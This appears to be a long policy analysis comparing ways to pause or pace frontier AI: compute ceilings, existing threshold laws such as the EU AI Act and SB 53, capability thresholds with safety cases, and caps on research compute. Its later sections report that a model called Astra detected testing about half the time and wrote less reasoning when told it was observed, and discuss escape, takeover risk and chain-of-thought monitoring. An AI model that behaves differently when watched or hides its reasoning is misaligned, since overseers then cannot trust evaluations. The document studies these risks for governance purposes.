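| Proposal | Prohibited above | Licensed or monitored above | Speed prohibited above | Speed licensed or monitored above |
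|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 for post-training | 10^22 FLOP | No limit | 16 H100-equivalents, about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP, on one reading | None given | None given | None given |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s | 10^17 FLOP/s |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s | 10^18 FLOP/s |

It is uncertain whether Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a ban on training above 10^25 FLOP. Koopmanschap and Barten list the figure as a prohibition, but the original paper mentions it as an example of what regulatory proposals often cite "as an initial ceiling" that triggers closer scrutiny when a developer crosses it. That is closer to a threshold for review than a ban. Koopmanschap co-wrote both papers and may well know what his co-authors intended, but the explicit prohibition appears only in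 his paper with Barten.

The first test activity, pretraining a new general-purpose model, takes 10^27 FLOP. A ceiling at that level would stop runs from growing much further and leave the existing industry largely intact, though under licence. A ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would limit runs to a thousandth of that size, and most companies that train general-purpose models would have to stop training new ones of the kind they sell.

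Higher ceilings are much easier to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude from a single open analysis that satellites can reliably spot a data centre with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, because of its large cooling equipment. A facility with 1,000 is much harder to tell apart from a hospital or an office building, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in three days and 10^25 in a month, but would need almost eight years to reach 10^27. A thousand H100s could reach 10^24 in a month. The MIRI draft therefore depends on finding sites that satellites would probably miss, which is why Scher and colleagues want to register nearly every cluster of chips. Regulators could enforce a ceiling of 10^27 with far less surveillance, provided that no training run below it is dangerous.

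Speed limits make a ceiling easier to police, because inspectors can count the chips in a building before anyone switches them on. They also fix the shortest time in which a cluster could reach a given total:

minimum training time = total FLOP ÷ speed in FLOP/s

At Aguirre's limit of 10^20 FLOP/s, a run of 10^27 FLOP takes at least 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. At the limit in *A Narrow Path*, 10^19 FLOP/s, the same run takes at least 10^8 seconds, or about 3.2 years. These times assume that every chip runs at peak speed throughout. At 40% utilisation, they become about 290 days and nearly eight years. The two limits correspond to about 100,000 and 10,000 H100s.

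The licensing tiers give the same times. A cluster running just below Aguirre's licensing speed would need 116 days to reach the licensing total of 10^25 FLOP, and one just below the speed in *A Narrow Path* would need 3.2 years. The two plans have the same ceilings, but *A Narrow Path* would give governments ten times as long to notice a violation and respond.

For runs within the ceiling, a speed limit slows training more than it stops it, as the first test activity shows. At exactly 10^27 FLOP, the run would reach both ceilings without exceeding them, but its 320,000 H100s have a combined peak speed of about 3.2 × 10^20 FLOP/s, which is over both speed limits. With a licence, the company could do the same run on a smaller cluster. Under Aguirre's limit, this would take 290 days instead of 90. Under the limit in *A Narrow Path*, it would take so long that the chips would be obsolete before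 the model was finished.

*A Narrow Path* requires a licence for any modification that increases an existing model's capabilities, rather than setting a numerical limit on post-training. This would cover small changes with large effects, which a compute limit would miss. But developers would have to predict a change's effect before making it, and avoiding such predictions was a main reason for choosing compute.

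### What existing laws count

Several laws already contain compute thresholds, but none of them prohibits a training run. A developer that crosses a threshold has to notify, test, report or publish.

The best-known example is the EU AI Act. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, then evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. It can also contest the classification. The Commission can change the threshold without going back to the full Parliament, as Al Ramiah and colleagues note with approval.

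California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Their developers must report critical safety incidents and publish basic information when they release a new model. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Its first version relied partly on the cost of training compute, but the amended version uses the same 10^26 operations and revenue test as California's law.

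| Law | Threshold | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notification, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 operations; extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Incident reports, transparency reports, published safety framework |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Published safety framework, incident reports |
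| US executive order of 2023, revoked in 2025 | 10^26 operations; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the federal government |

The same model can have different compute totals under different laws, partly because they differ on whether to count later training. Both the EU and California add compute from fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the original run's total, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by treating each stage as a separate project. The MIRI draft has no such rule, although a prohibition needs one more than a reporting duty does.

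Regulators also have to decide how to count the compute a second company uses to modify a model. The Commission's guidelines treat that company as the provider of a new model only if the modification used more than one third of the original training compute. For DeepSeek-V3, which was trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, the threshold would be 10^24 FLOP. The MIRI draft would prohibit the modification at 10^23. A relative test makes sense for deciding who has to do the paperwork, because it spares small firms that adapt large models. It would be a strange basis for a ceiling, because it would let others use more compute to modify a model the bigger and more capable the original was.

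Synthetic data, which one model generates to train another, can matter more than either. The EU counts the compute used to generate it. California's definition mentions the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, but not data generation.

Counting the compute used to generate training data can move a model across a threshold. The model from the earlier example, with 10^11 parameters and 10^13 training tokens, needs 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which is below the EU's threshold. Suppose that a larger model with 10^12 parameters wrote all of its training data. Generating a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, so producing the data took 2 × 10^12 × 10^13 = 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Including this brings the total to 2.6 × 10^25, more than twice the threshold. Real training sets mix human and synthetic text, so the effect is usually smaller, but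 a ceiling that ignored data generation would count only a fraction of the compute used to produce some models.

The revoked US order, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, is the clearest case of a threshold that depends on what a model learns from. Companies had to report general models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. *Compute Thresholds*, a wiki page, attributes the lower figure to concern about biological weapons. Limiting it to biological models addressed that danger without requiring reports on every medium-sized model. However, a general model could learn a great deal of biology from a small share of its data, and the lower threshold would not apply because the model was not trained "mainly" on biological sequences.

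The order also required companies to report any computing cluster with a peak speed of 10^20 operations per second and fast internal connections. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, by the law firm Fenwick, interprets the order as covering a model trained with more than 10^26 operations only if it was trained on such a cluster. But the clause it cites concerned foreign customers of American cloud companies. The general reporting duty listed large models and large clusters separately, so it would have covered a model trained across several sites.

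None of these numbers is good evidence for where to set a ban. A reporting threshold that is too low makes some harmless companies fill in forms, while a ban that is equally low takes useful models away from everyone. If the line is too high, a regulator who receives reports can still react to a surprise, but a ceiling does nothing about models below it. So the use of 10^25 FLOP in both the EU AI Act and proposals for a pause doesn't show agreement about what is dangerous.

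### The seven test activities under the MIRI draft

| No. | Activity | Result under the training and chip limits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pretraining a new general-purpose model, 10^27 FLOP | Prohibited; a thousand times the ceiling |
| 2 | Reinforcement learning on an older model, 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited; ten times the limit for post-training |
| 3 | Fine-tuning an open-weight model, 10^21 FLOP on 8 H100s | Allowed without a report |
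| 4 | Training a protein-structure model, 10^23 FLOP on 100 H100s | Allowed with approval, in a monitored facility |
| 5 | An interpretability experiment on a frontier model | Allowed; larger clusters must be in monitored facilities |
| 6 | Serving an existing model to customers | Allowed; larger clusters must be in monitored facilities |
| 7 | Using an existing model to design and run experiments for its successor | Mostly untouched by the training limits |

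The second activity would not exceed the main ceiling, so only the separate limit for post-training would stop it. The older model might already be far more capable than anything the company could legally train from scratch.

The draft's result for the protein model is defensible, but the process is clumsy. The developer needs two inspectors' signatures to train a model that cannot write text, while the fine-tuner needs none. An exemption for medical technology would probably help. The developer would also have to move the work to a declared site or rent chips there, which is a real burden for a university laboratory, though much smaller than a ban.

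Fine-tuning on eight H100s is well within the draft's legal limits. The draft has to allow it because nobody could monitor every cluster of that size, so people could keep adapting open-weight models in small ways. If a modest amount of fine-tuning could make one of those models dangerous, neither the compute limits nor the chip limit would prevent it.

Article IV mostly does not cover the seventh activity. Running an existing model is inference, which the draft permits, and a company can run any number of experiments without approval if each uses less than 10^22 FLOP. Scher and colleagues rely on separate restrictions on research to stop this work. They left inference otherwise unrestricted partly because, as of August 2025, existing models did not seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence by much. That judgement is already out of date, because the leading companies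 have since handed parts of their AI research to their models.

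## Capability thresholds that require safeguards before a developer goes further

Supporters of capability thresholds believe a model's danger depends on what it can do and how well its developer can control it. They would let development continue up to a certain level of ability, then stop it until the developer shows that its safeguards are good enough for that level. They object to a compute ceiling because it treats two companies alike if they plan training runs of the same size, even if one has tested its safeguards thoroughly and the other has none.

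Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the head of OpenAI each published a version of this idea on 30 November 2026. Neither OpenAI's version nor the provisions of Amodei's discussed below specify a level at which development would have to stop.

### Amodei's case

Amodei thinks the size of the risk from AI depends on how companies build it, and he rejects the comparison to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. Whether someone can use a model to make a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards. To keep control of the model, the developer needs careful training, tools for seeing what happens inside it, and a willingness to hold it back when something looks wrong.

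The federal law Amodei proposes has five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on using AI to improve AI, and pacing of the frontier. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes several of its provisions. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would then test frontier models, mainly for biological and cybersecurity dangers, loss of control and threats to national security, according to UA.News. If a model posed an unacceptable risk to the public, the government could block its release, as well as training and use inside the company. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for these decisions, so that officials can't make them arbitrarily or in secret.

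Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, called for the government to have the power to block dangerous deployments. The power to block training would go much further, because it could prevent a dangerous model from being built.

Lifland reports that Amodei prefers capability thresholds to caps on the compute that companies spend on AI research. This fits his account of risk, because a cap slows careful and careless companies equally and gives neither a reason to improve its safeguards, whereas a threshold lets a company proceed once its safeguards are ready. Thresholds also benefit a company that expects to be among the first to meet the safeguard requirements.

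Amodei calls a general pause infeasible and undesirable. His objection rests on three claims: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and companies can build it safely. The first is an argument against the United States pausing alone. Zvi would like Amodei to say whether he would want a pause that bound every relevant country, and his answer would clarify a lot. The second claim counts against a long pause more than a short one, and 80,000 Hours points out in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) that today's models could still transform science and medicine during a pause.

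The third claim matters most. If companies can build powerful AI safely, a general pause sacrifices a great deal for little gain. If they can't, a threshold system applied honestly would turn into a pause anyway, because nobody would qualify to continue. Zvi finds no explanation in the essay of why Amodei believes the third claim. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would require an international agreement.

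Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, makes the more practical objection that a country that pauses and later resumes may end up in a worse position than before. He would rather see development speed up or slow down according to how well institutions are coping, but he complains that nobody has worked out what that would mean in practice.

### OpenAI's two principles

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposes limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and as people become more capable. Altman and Brockman reason that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI, one that reliably pursues the goals its makers intended, if it were vastly beyond human understanding.

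They also want developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. This second principle alone would let a developer with excellent safeguards continue indefinitely, but the limit relative to people would stop even that developer.

"Relative to people" could mean relative to a typical adult, the best specialist in each field, or a specialist working with AI tools. Under the last reading, each new model would raise the human standard and so loosen the limit on the next one. OpenAI doesn't say which it means. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" on X, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance,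 or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

Models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable, so OpenAI thinks the criteria for passing the first threshold should focus on monitorability, meaning how well people can tell what a model is doing and why.

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued for an industry standard that specifies a first limit and the concrete achievement that would allow developers to go beyond it. His example of such an achievement is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other models read the reasoning a model writes down as it works. He would set the limit partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text.

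Pachocki argues that models gain surprising new abilities as they become more capable overall, and that developers may not be testing for the next important one. He thinks AI could produce a rush of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, and he doubts that research on alignment and monitoring would keep up. This is a good argument for a limit on general ability, because a list of known dangers can't include an ability nobody has foreseen. It doesn't help much with deciding where to set that limit, and Pachocki doesn't propose a level.

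Altman backed the essay, according to The Standard's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan welcomed shared measures and published Anthropic's own figures, but saw drawbacks in using the essay's metric as a limit.

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that the leading developers might agree to cap the yearly growth of capability at the frontier. It also proposed an international authority to inspect projects above a capability or compute threshold. By November 2025 the company was saying that nobody should "deploy" superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them, as quoted in Das (2025), *Superintelligence can result in catastrophic risks, warns OpenAI*. The 2026 statement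 puts the condition on further progress rather than deployment, which is much closer to a pause.

### Levels that companies already use

Companies have had their own capability thresholds for several years. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve companies, including Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. It describes a capability threshold as a point at which a specific ability would pose severe risk and require new safeguards.

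OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in the version of April 2025, defines two levels for cyberattacks:

| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI has to do |
|---|---|---|
| High | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice | Have sufficient safeguards before release |
| Critical | Find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Have sufficient safeguards during development as well; halt further development until it has specified what they are |

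The difference between the two levels matters for a pause because a model at the High level can delay a product, but only one at the Critical level can stop development. Both levels concern only one kind of danger, so a model could become much better at AI research without approaching either.

Astra has been the framework's hardest test so far. On 1 September 2026, after the August pauses, OpenAI classed Astra as its first Critical model. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that the company reserved the model's full cyber abilities for a small group of testers. OpenAI began the wider release within days. The Critical level therefore contributed to a delay in training and to restrictions on use, but OpenAI itself had defined the level, judged whether Astra had reached it and decided when the safeguards were sufficient.

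The companies' commitments also depend on what their rivals do. 80,000 Hours reports that OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Under the framework, OpenAI would first confirm that the risk had changed and would announce the adjustment publicly.

In February 2026, Anthropic weakened the commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under version 3.0, it would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The new policy relies more on published safety plans and risk reports.

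That revision is hard to reconcile with Amodei's November promise to stop if Anthropic came to believe that it couldn't build AI safely, since the promise included no condition about a lead. Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining is closer to the original pledge. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei ties the delay to a higher standard of alignment and security. UA.News reports some of the work towards that standard, including training sensitive models on isolated clusters and fixing more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Those are real improvements, but outsiders can't tell from the number of fixed vulnerabilities how many remain or how many Anthropic would tolerate.

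The best argument for turning company thresholds into a common rule is that a company can use uncertainty about its rivals as an excuse to weaken its own. OpenAI complains that it often makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. A law would remove that excuse, at least among companies in the same country.

### What a safety case has to prove

A developer that reaches a threshold needs some way to earn permission to continue. The usual proposal is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil platforms have used safety cases for decades. The operator has to make the argument, and a regulator looks for flaws in it.

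Suppose a company wants its engineers to use a new model to write code. Its main claim might be that the model won't escape the company's control during that work. It could support this claim in several ways:

- **The model lacks the ability.** Testers gave it tools and hints and it still failed to break out.
- **The controls would stop it.** Teams attacked the isolation and monitoring, and the safeguards held.
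- **The model doesn't try.** It behaved well in many realistic situations, and interpretability tools found no sign of hidden aims.

The first argument is the simplest, but it stops holding as models improve. Above a capability threshold, a developer has to rely more on the other two, and the evidence for them is much harder to collect. If a model makes no escape attempt in 1,000 independent test runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true rate of attempts is still about 0.3%, so a developer planning a million similar runs could not rule out about 3,000 attempts.

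Even that calculation assumes that the model behaves in tests as it does in real work, which was doubtful for Astra. According to 80,000 Hours, Astra detected that it was being tested about half the time, and it wrote much less in its chain of thought when testers told it that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. A strict safety-case rule requires the developer to show that the model is safe, so the testers' doubt would have been a sufficient reason to stop.

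### The Statement on Superintelligence

The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, organised by the Future of Life Institute, also defines its limit by capability, but it calls on governments to ban the development of superintelligence. It describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The signatories, who include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, would lift the ban only once scientists broadly agreed that developers would build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supported building it.

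Requiring scientific consensus and public support is stricter than requiring a safety case. A company can write a safety case for its own model and persuade an auditor, but it can't produce a scientific consensus by itself. The public support condition would keep the ban in place even if every expert agreed that superintelligence was safe. OpenAI comes close to this second condition when it writes that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, though it proposes no vote or other procedure for deciding.

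The prohibition applies only to developing superintelligence. Under the statement's wording, a company could train a model that outperformed humans at most cognitive tasks and use it to speed up AI research, until that work amounted to developing superintelligence. Nobody knows how to tell in advance which training run would produce superintelligence, which is partly why the MIRI draft treaty relies on compute limits.

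The statement is a declaration rather than a draft law, so it can reasonably leave most details to others. It would still need to specify who measures scientific consensus and public support, and how a government would intervene before a developer succeeded.

### Stopping near the edge

The most developed criticism of this approach comes from the AI Futures Project, which favours acting sooner. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) describes a rule under which a company, before deploying a model, must argue convincingly that the model will not cause harm or escape control. If outside auditors are not convinced, the company must halt development until it has addressed their concerns.

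Westover thinks it would be a mistake to pace AI only by blocking deployments that would cause direct harm, even if a magic box could always identify them. Spies could still steal a company's algorithms, or a dangerous model it had built but not deployed. A halt might also come too late. He compares the approach to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is may find the brakes weaker than expected.

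He thinks waiting also makes an international agreement harder to reach. Slowing down now is a visible sacrifice, so it shows a company's intentions more credibly than a promise to stop later. If the stop came suddenly, governments would have little time to negotiate. Companies might also avoid releasing models or running cyber tests for fear of triggering a halt, which would leave the public knowing less about what AI could do.

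But no such box exists, and Westover's other main objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of causing serious harm is safe. Auditors would have to rely on disputed judgements while companies pressed them to approve their models. He expects that dangerous development would continue "with a stamp of approval". Regulators could also favour some companies over others. Zvi has a similar worry about Amodei's risk reports, because he can't see how to specify one that would be hard for a determined company to game.

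Westover adds that the approach might pause development for too long and let an adversary get ahead. This is the opposite of his fear that auditors would approve too much, but a system based on poor judgement could make both mistakes.

The best reply to the magic-box argument is that Amodei's and Pachocki's proposals both apply before a product is finished, so the argument has much less force against them. Amodei's version covers training and internal use as well as release, and his risk assessments include security. Pachocki would have developers stop at an agreed limit, before building a model beyond it.

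Defenders can also point out that every temporary pause needs a test for ending it. Westover wants governments to attempt an international ban on AI until there is a science of how to build powerful AI safely. Someone would have to judge when that science was good enough, much as they would assess a safety case. He accepts that risk assessment should inform the pace of development, but objects to waiting for it to mature before slowing down.

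If Westover is right that nobody can yet make a convincing case for a dangerous model, auditors who strictly enforced a threshold would already stop every such model. The dispute is then about whether auditors would refuse to approve them. Defenders of waiting also argue that an early halt would keep researchers from studying more capable models, which is how they learn a great deal about dangerous behaviour.

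This reply deals well with the narrow rule that Westover describes, but less well with his doubts about enforcement, which the Astra release supports. A government regulator would have fewer commercial reasons to approve, but it would be interpreting the same ambiguous tests, probably with less knowledge of the model than the company had.

Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security, governance and risk management to slow down later when it matters (*One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano, 2026). He sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board but was speaking for himself. On this view, a capability threshold is worth having, but companies and governments must build the means to enforce it before anyone can safely rely on it.

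### The seven test activities

| No. | Activity | Under Amodei's principles | Under OpenAI's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pretraining a new general-purpose model, 10^27 FLOP | Risk assessment first; the government could block it | Allowed up to a first limit that OpenAI has not set |
| 2 | Reinforcement learning on an older model, 10^24 FLOP | Depends on whether the result counts as a new frontier model | Depends on which measurements define the limit |
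| 3 | Fine-tuning an open-weight model, 10^21 FLOP | Probably outside the rules, which address frontier companies | Probably allowed, unless the result exceeds a limit |
| 4 | Training a protein-structure model, 10^23 FLOP | Probably outside the rules | Probably outside the limits |
| 5 | An interpretability experiment on a frontier model | Allowed, subject to any block on internal use | Allowed; may help meet the monitoring condition |
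| 6 | Serving an existing model to customers | Allowed unless the government finds an unacceptable risk | Allowed if the model is below the limit |
| 7 | Using an existing model to design and run experiments for its successor | Risk assessment for internal use, plus a separate waiting period | Allowed until the successor reaches a limit |

Under both proposals, whether a pretraining run is allowed depends on the abilities of a model that doesn't exist yet. A regulator could rely on a forecast of those abilities, or require tests on partly trained versions and stop the run when one passed the threshold. By then, the company would already have a model above the threshold. Neither proposal specifies whether the company would have to delete that model, store it securely or give it to safety researchers.

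Amodei's and OpenAI's proposals could both miss an older model that becomes dangerous through further reinforcement learning. A capability rule should cover such a model regardless of how much compute was used, which is an advantage over a compute ceiling. But Amodei's assessments apply when a company starts training or internally using a "new frontier model", and an updated old one may not qualify. OpenAI's limit uses perplexity, which is measured before reinforcement learning and so would not capture the gain. The limit would therefore depend on the other evaluations OpenAI mentions but does not name.

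Both proposals treat the protein model more sensibly than a compute ceiling does, because neither depends on how much compute was used to train it. The model could still be dangerous if it helped someone design a toxin. Amodei wants frontier models tested for biological dangers, but a specialised model would need its own threshold.

The interpretability experiment becomes harder to judge once a model crosses a capability threshold. Researchers may need to run it to develop the monitoring that would allow work to continue, but running it is part of the risk. An exemption for safety work would solve this only if the experiment took place in a secure environment, and neither company has described what such an environment would require.

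Pachocki wants a measure that works no matter how much of the development AI does. Under his limit, a company could therefore let its models do most of the research on their successor until that successor came close to the limit. He and Kaplan both say developers should avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, but limiting the finished model's ability would not by itself prevent that.

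## Limits on the compute and models used for AI research

Another group of proposals would slow the research itself by restricting the compute and models used for it. Some limit the share of its chips that a company can devote to making AI more capable. Others limit which models can be used, usually by making a company wait before its newest model can help build the next one.

### Why postponing large runs does little by itself

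If a regulator postpones only the final training run, the smaller experiments that feed into it continue, and the run starts later with better algorithms and data. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, calls the improvements that accumulate during the delay a "software overhang". China could steal them before the run starts, and they could cause a sudden jump in capability once it does.

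Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay of one pretraining run, while research continues, pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is a little higher. Even if it were twice the estimate, continuing research would make up about 85% of the lost time.

AI research is also speeding up. Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found a roughly twofold speed-up at Anthropic, with an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. METR thinks that AI doing AI research probably accounts for most of the speed-up. It saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't assess that finding.

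Recursive self-improvement is a cycle in which AI models help build more capable models, which then help build the next ones. It is awkward to regulate because some of it is routine. Amodei, in a passage Lifland quotes, describes a spectrum. At one end, companies have for years used models to speed up calculations on their chips and write code for filtering data. At the other end, a model would build its successor with no human intervention or understanding, and the successor would do the same. Amodei doesn't think AI can do this yet, but thinks it may be able to soon.

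Most proposals ration something that officials can count, such as chips or days. A ban on all AI assistance would also stop routine work, while a ban on only the most extreme uses might take effect after people had already lost track of the research.

Rationing chips slows AI progress only if that progress depends on compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) presents a simple model in which it does. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete reliably, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Time horizons and compute have both grown at steady rates, and the paper assumes that better algorithms come from experiments that need compute. Under that assumption, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon, so a horizon that had been doubling every four months would double every eight.

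The paper acknowledges that the assumption is contestable. The assumption rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI researchers keep finding better algorithms at an accelerating pace without more chips. If that can happen, a compute cap would delay AI progress by less than the paper's model implies, and restricting which AI models do the research would matter more.

### Four options from August 2026

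In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, listed four ways the US government could slow frontier AI development. The group suggested introducing them roughly in order of difficulty, but using only one of the middle two.

The simplest option is a temporary stop on improving frontier models, including unreleased ones. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to spend all their compute on inference for customers. Without exceptions, that requirement would also stop safety experiments, which is a good reason not to leave it in place for long.

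Under the second option, companies would have to use a minimum share of their compute to serve customers, for example 70%, and another share for safety research that they publish, for example 25%. That would leave 5% for all work that makes models more capable. A company with computing power equal to a million H100s could use the equivalent of 50,000 for that work. It would probably have to cut its prices to find enough customers for the 700,000 set aside for them.

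The publication requirement is meant to spare auditors from judging whether each safety project is really capabilities research. If a company used its safety share to improve its models, it would pay for the work alone but share the results with every competitor. But if researchers had to publish everything, they might avoid using the company's best code and algorithms, which would make their safety work less relevant to its real models. The AI Futures Project would therefore start with a safety minimum of about 5%, allow exceptions for code that would reveal a model's design, and raise the minimum to about 25% once the arrangement worked. It still expects some safety work to advance capabilities, so when it models the policy, it counts the safety share as contributing as much to capabilities as another 5% of compute would.

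The third option limits which models may do AI research. The group's best guess is to allow only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. A government could instead set a limit on a general capability score, such as Epoch AI's index, but a date is simpler to check.

The last option is a ceiling on risk. Independent assessors with employee-level access would estimate the chance that each company causes an existential catastrophe over a set period, and the company would have to stay below, for example, 1% a month. The number comes from an illustration in which going at full speed carries a 75% chance of AI takeover and a well-run ceiling reduces it to about 40%. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month for 18 months, the combined risk would be:

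1 − 0.99^(3 × 18) ≈ 42%

A monthly ceiling on risk would have to fall as development slowed, because the risk would build up over more months. If the same stretch of development took 30 months, a 1% monthly risk would add up to about 60%. Even 1% is very high by the standards of other industries. The AI Futures Project notes that the US aviation regulator allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

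In August the group considered this last option the ideal, if regulators could carry it out well. A fixed compute share gains most of its extra time early, while models are still fairly weak. Extra time would be worth more later, when the dangers would be greater and more capable models could help with safety research. By November the group was arguing against relying on safety cases for now, for the reasons Westover gives, and had developed the compute shares into a much more detailed plan. Starting with compute shares and leaving safety cases for later seems right, because nobody can yet measure a 1% risk of catastrophe, whereas auditors can already count chip-hours.

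### From a compute log to a cap

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) begins with a record of what every chip is doing. The company logs each job in a database, with the type of chip, the time it ran and the chip-hours it used. For research jobs, the company also records the owner, the code and the data. For inference, it records the model and the account that made the request. If an AI agent started the job, the company records which agent, so an auditor can trace a chain of automated experiments back to its origin.

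The company then converts the chip-hours to a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and classifies the jobs using both AI and human review. Anything that makes models more capable counts as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety. This includes experiments on algorithms and data, generating and filtering data, training more capable models, and any internal inference that supports these. Dean and Larsen admit they have no precise definition and that there are many edge cases. The company also estimates its idle compute, which includes spare chips and new racks not yet running.

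The company then publishes a report, perhaps every two weeks. It discloses the share of compute in each category, the company's method, its estimated error rate and short descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that the company classed as non-capabilities work. Larger projects are more likely to be chosen. If the 30 draws are independent, a project with 10% of the non-capabilities compute has a 96% chance of appearing in any one report. A project with 1% has only a 26% chance, but it would almost certainly appear at least once if it lasted a year.

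An outside auditor would verify the disclosure. Dean and Larsen would have companies publish it first as part of the safety framework that California's SB 53 already requires, and later in a form that carries real legal liability, such as a financial filing. They expect this would also lead to more internal checking, because a company's chief executive and board would want to be sure the numbers were right.

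Only after this does the cap apply. Dean and Larsen give an invented company as an example:

| Use of compute | Before the cap | After the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and training | 64% | 19% |
| Customer inference that feeds back into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer inference | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguard classifiers, which check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
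| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The capabilities share (the first two rows combined) falls from 66% to 20%. If the company has a million H100-equivalents, that is a drop from 660,000 to 200,000. Most of the freed chips go to customers, but research outside the capabilities category also gets almost three times as much compute. That could help safety researchers a good deal if the company can find enough people to use it.

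In the blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a stricter cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They use that term for a period in which AIs doing AI research make capabilities rise extremely fast. They don't think the extra year would be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to negotiate something more durable, such as an international agreement. They published quickly because they think the situation is urgent, and they are "not very confident in any given detail".

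Capping the share of a company's compute that goes to research doesn't cap the amount. The example company's research share would fall from 66% to 15%, a 4.4-fold cut, but if its total compute doubled every year, it would be back to its original amount of research compute in a little over two years. A regulator would have to keep lowering the percentage or limit the amount directly, which would need fewer adjustments as companies buy more chips. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* takes the second approach, with a hard cap on a company's total research compute, a progressive tax below the cap, and a separate limit on individual training runs as a backstop. The hard cap is meant for dangers that could appear suddenly, such as misaligned AI, and the tax is meant for social harms that grow gradually.

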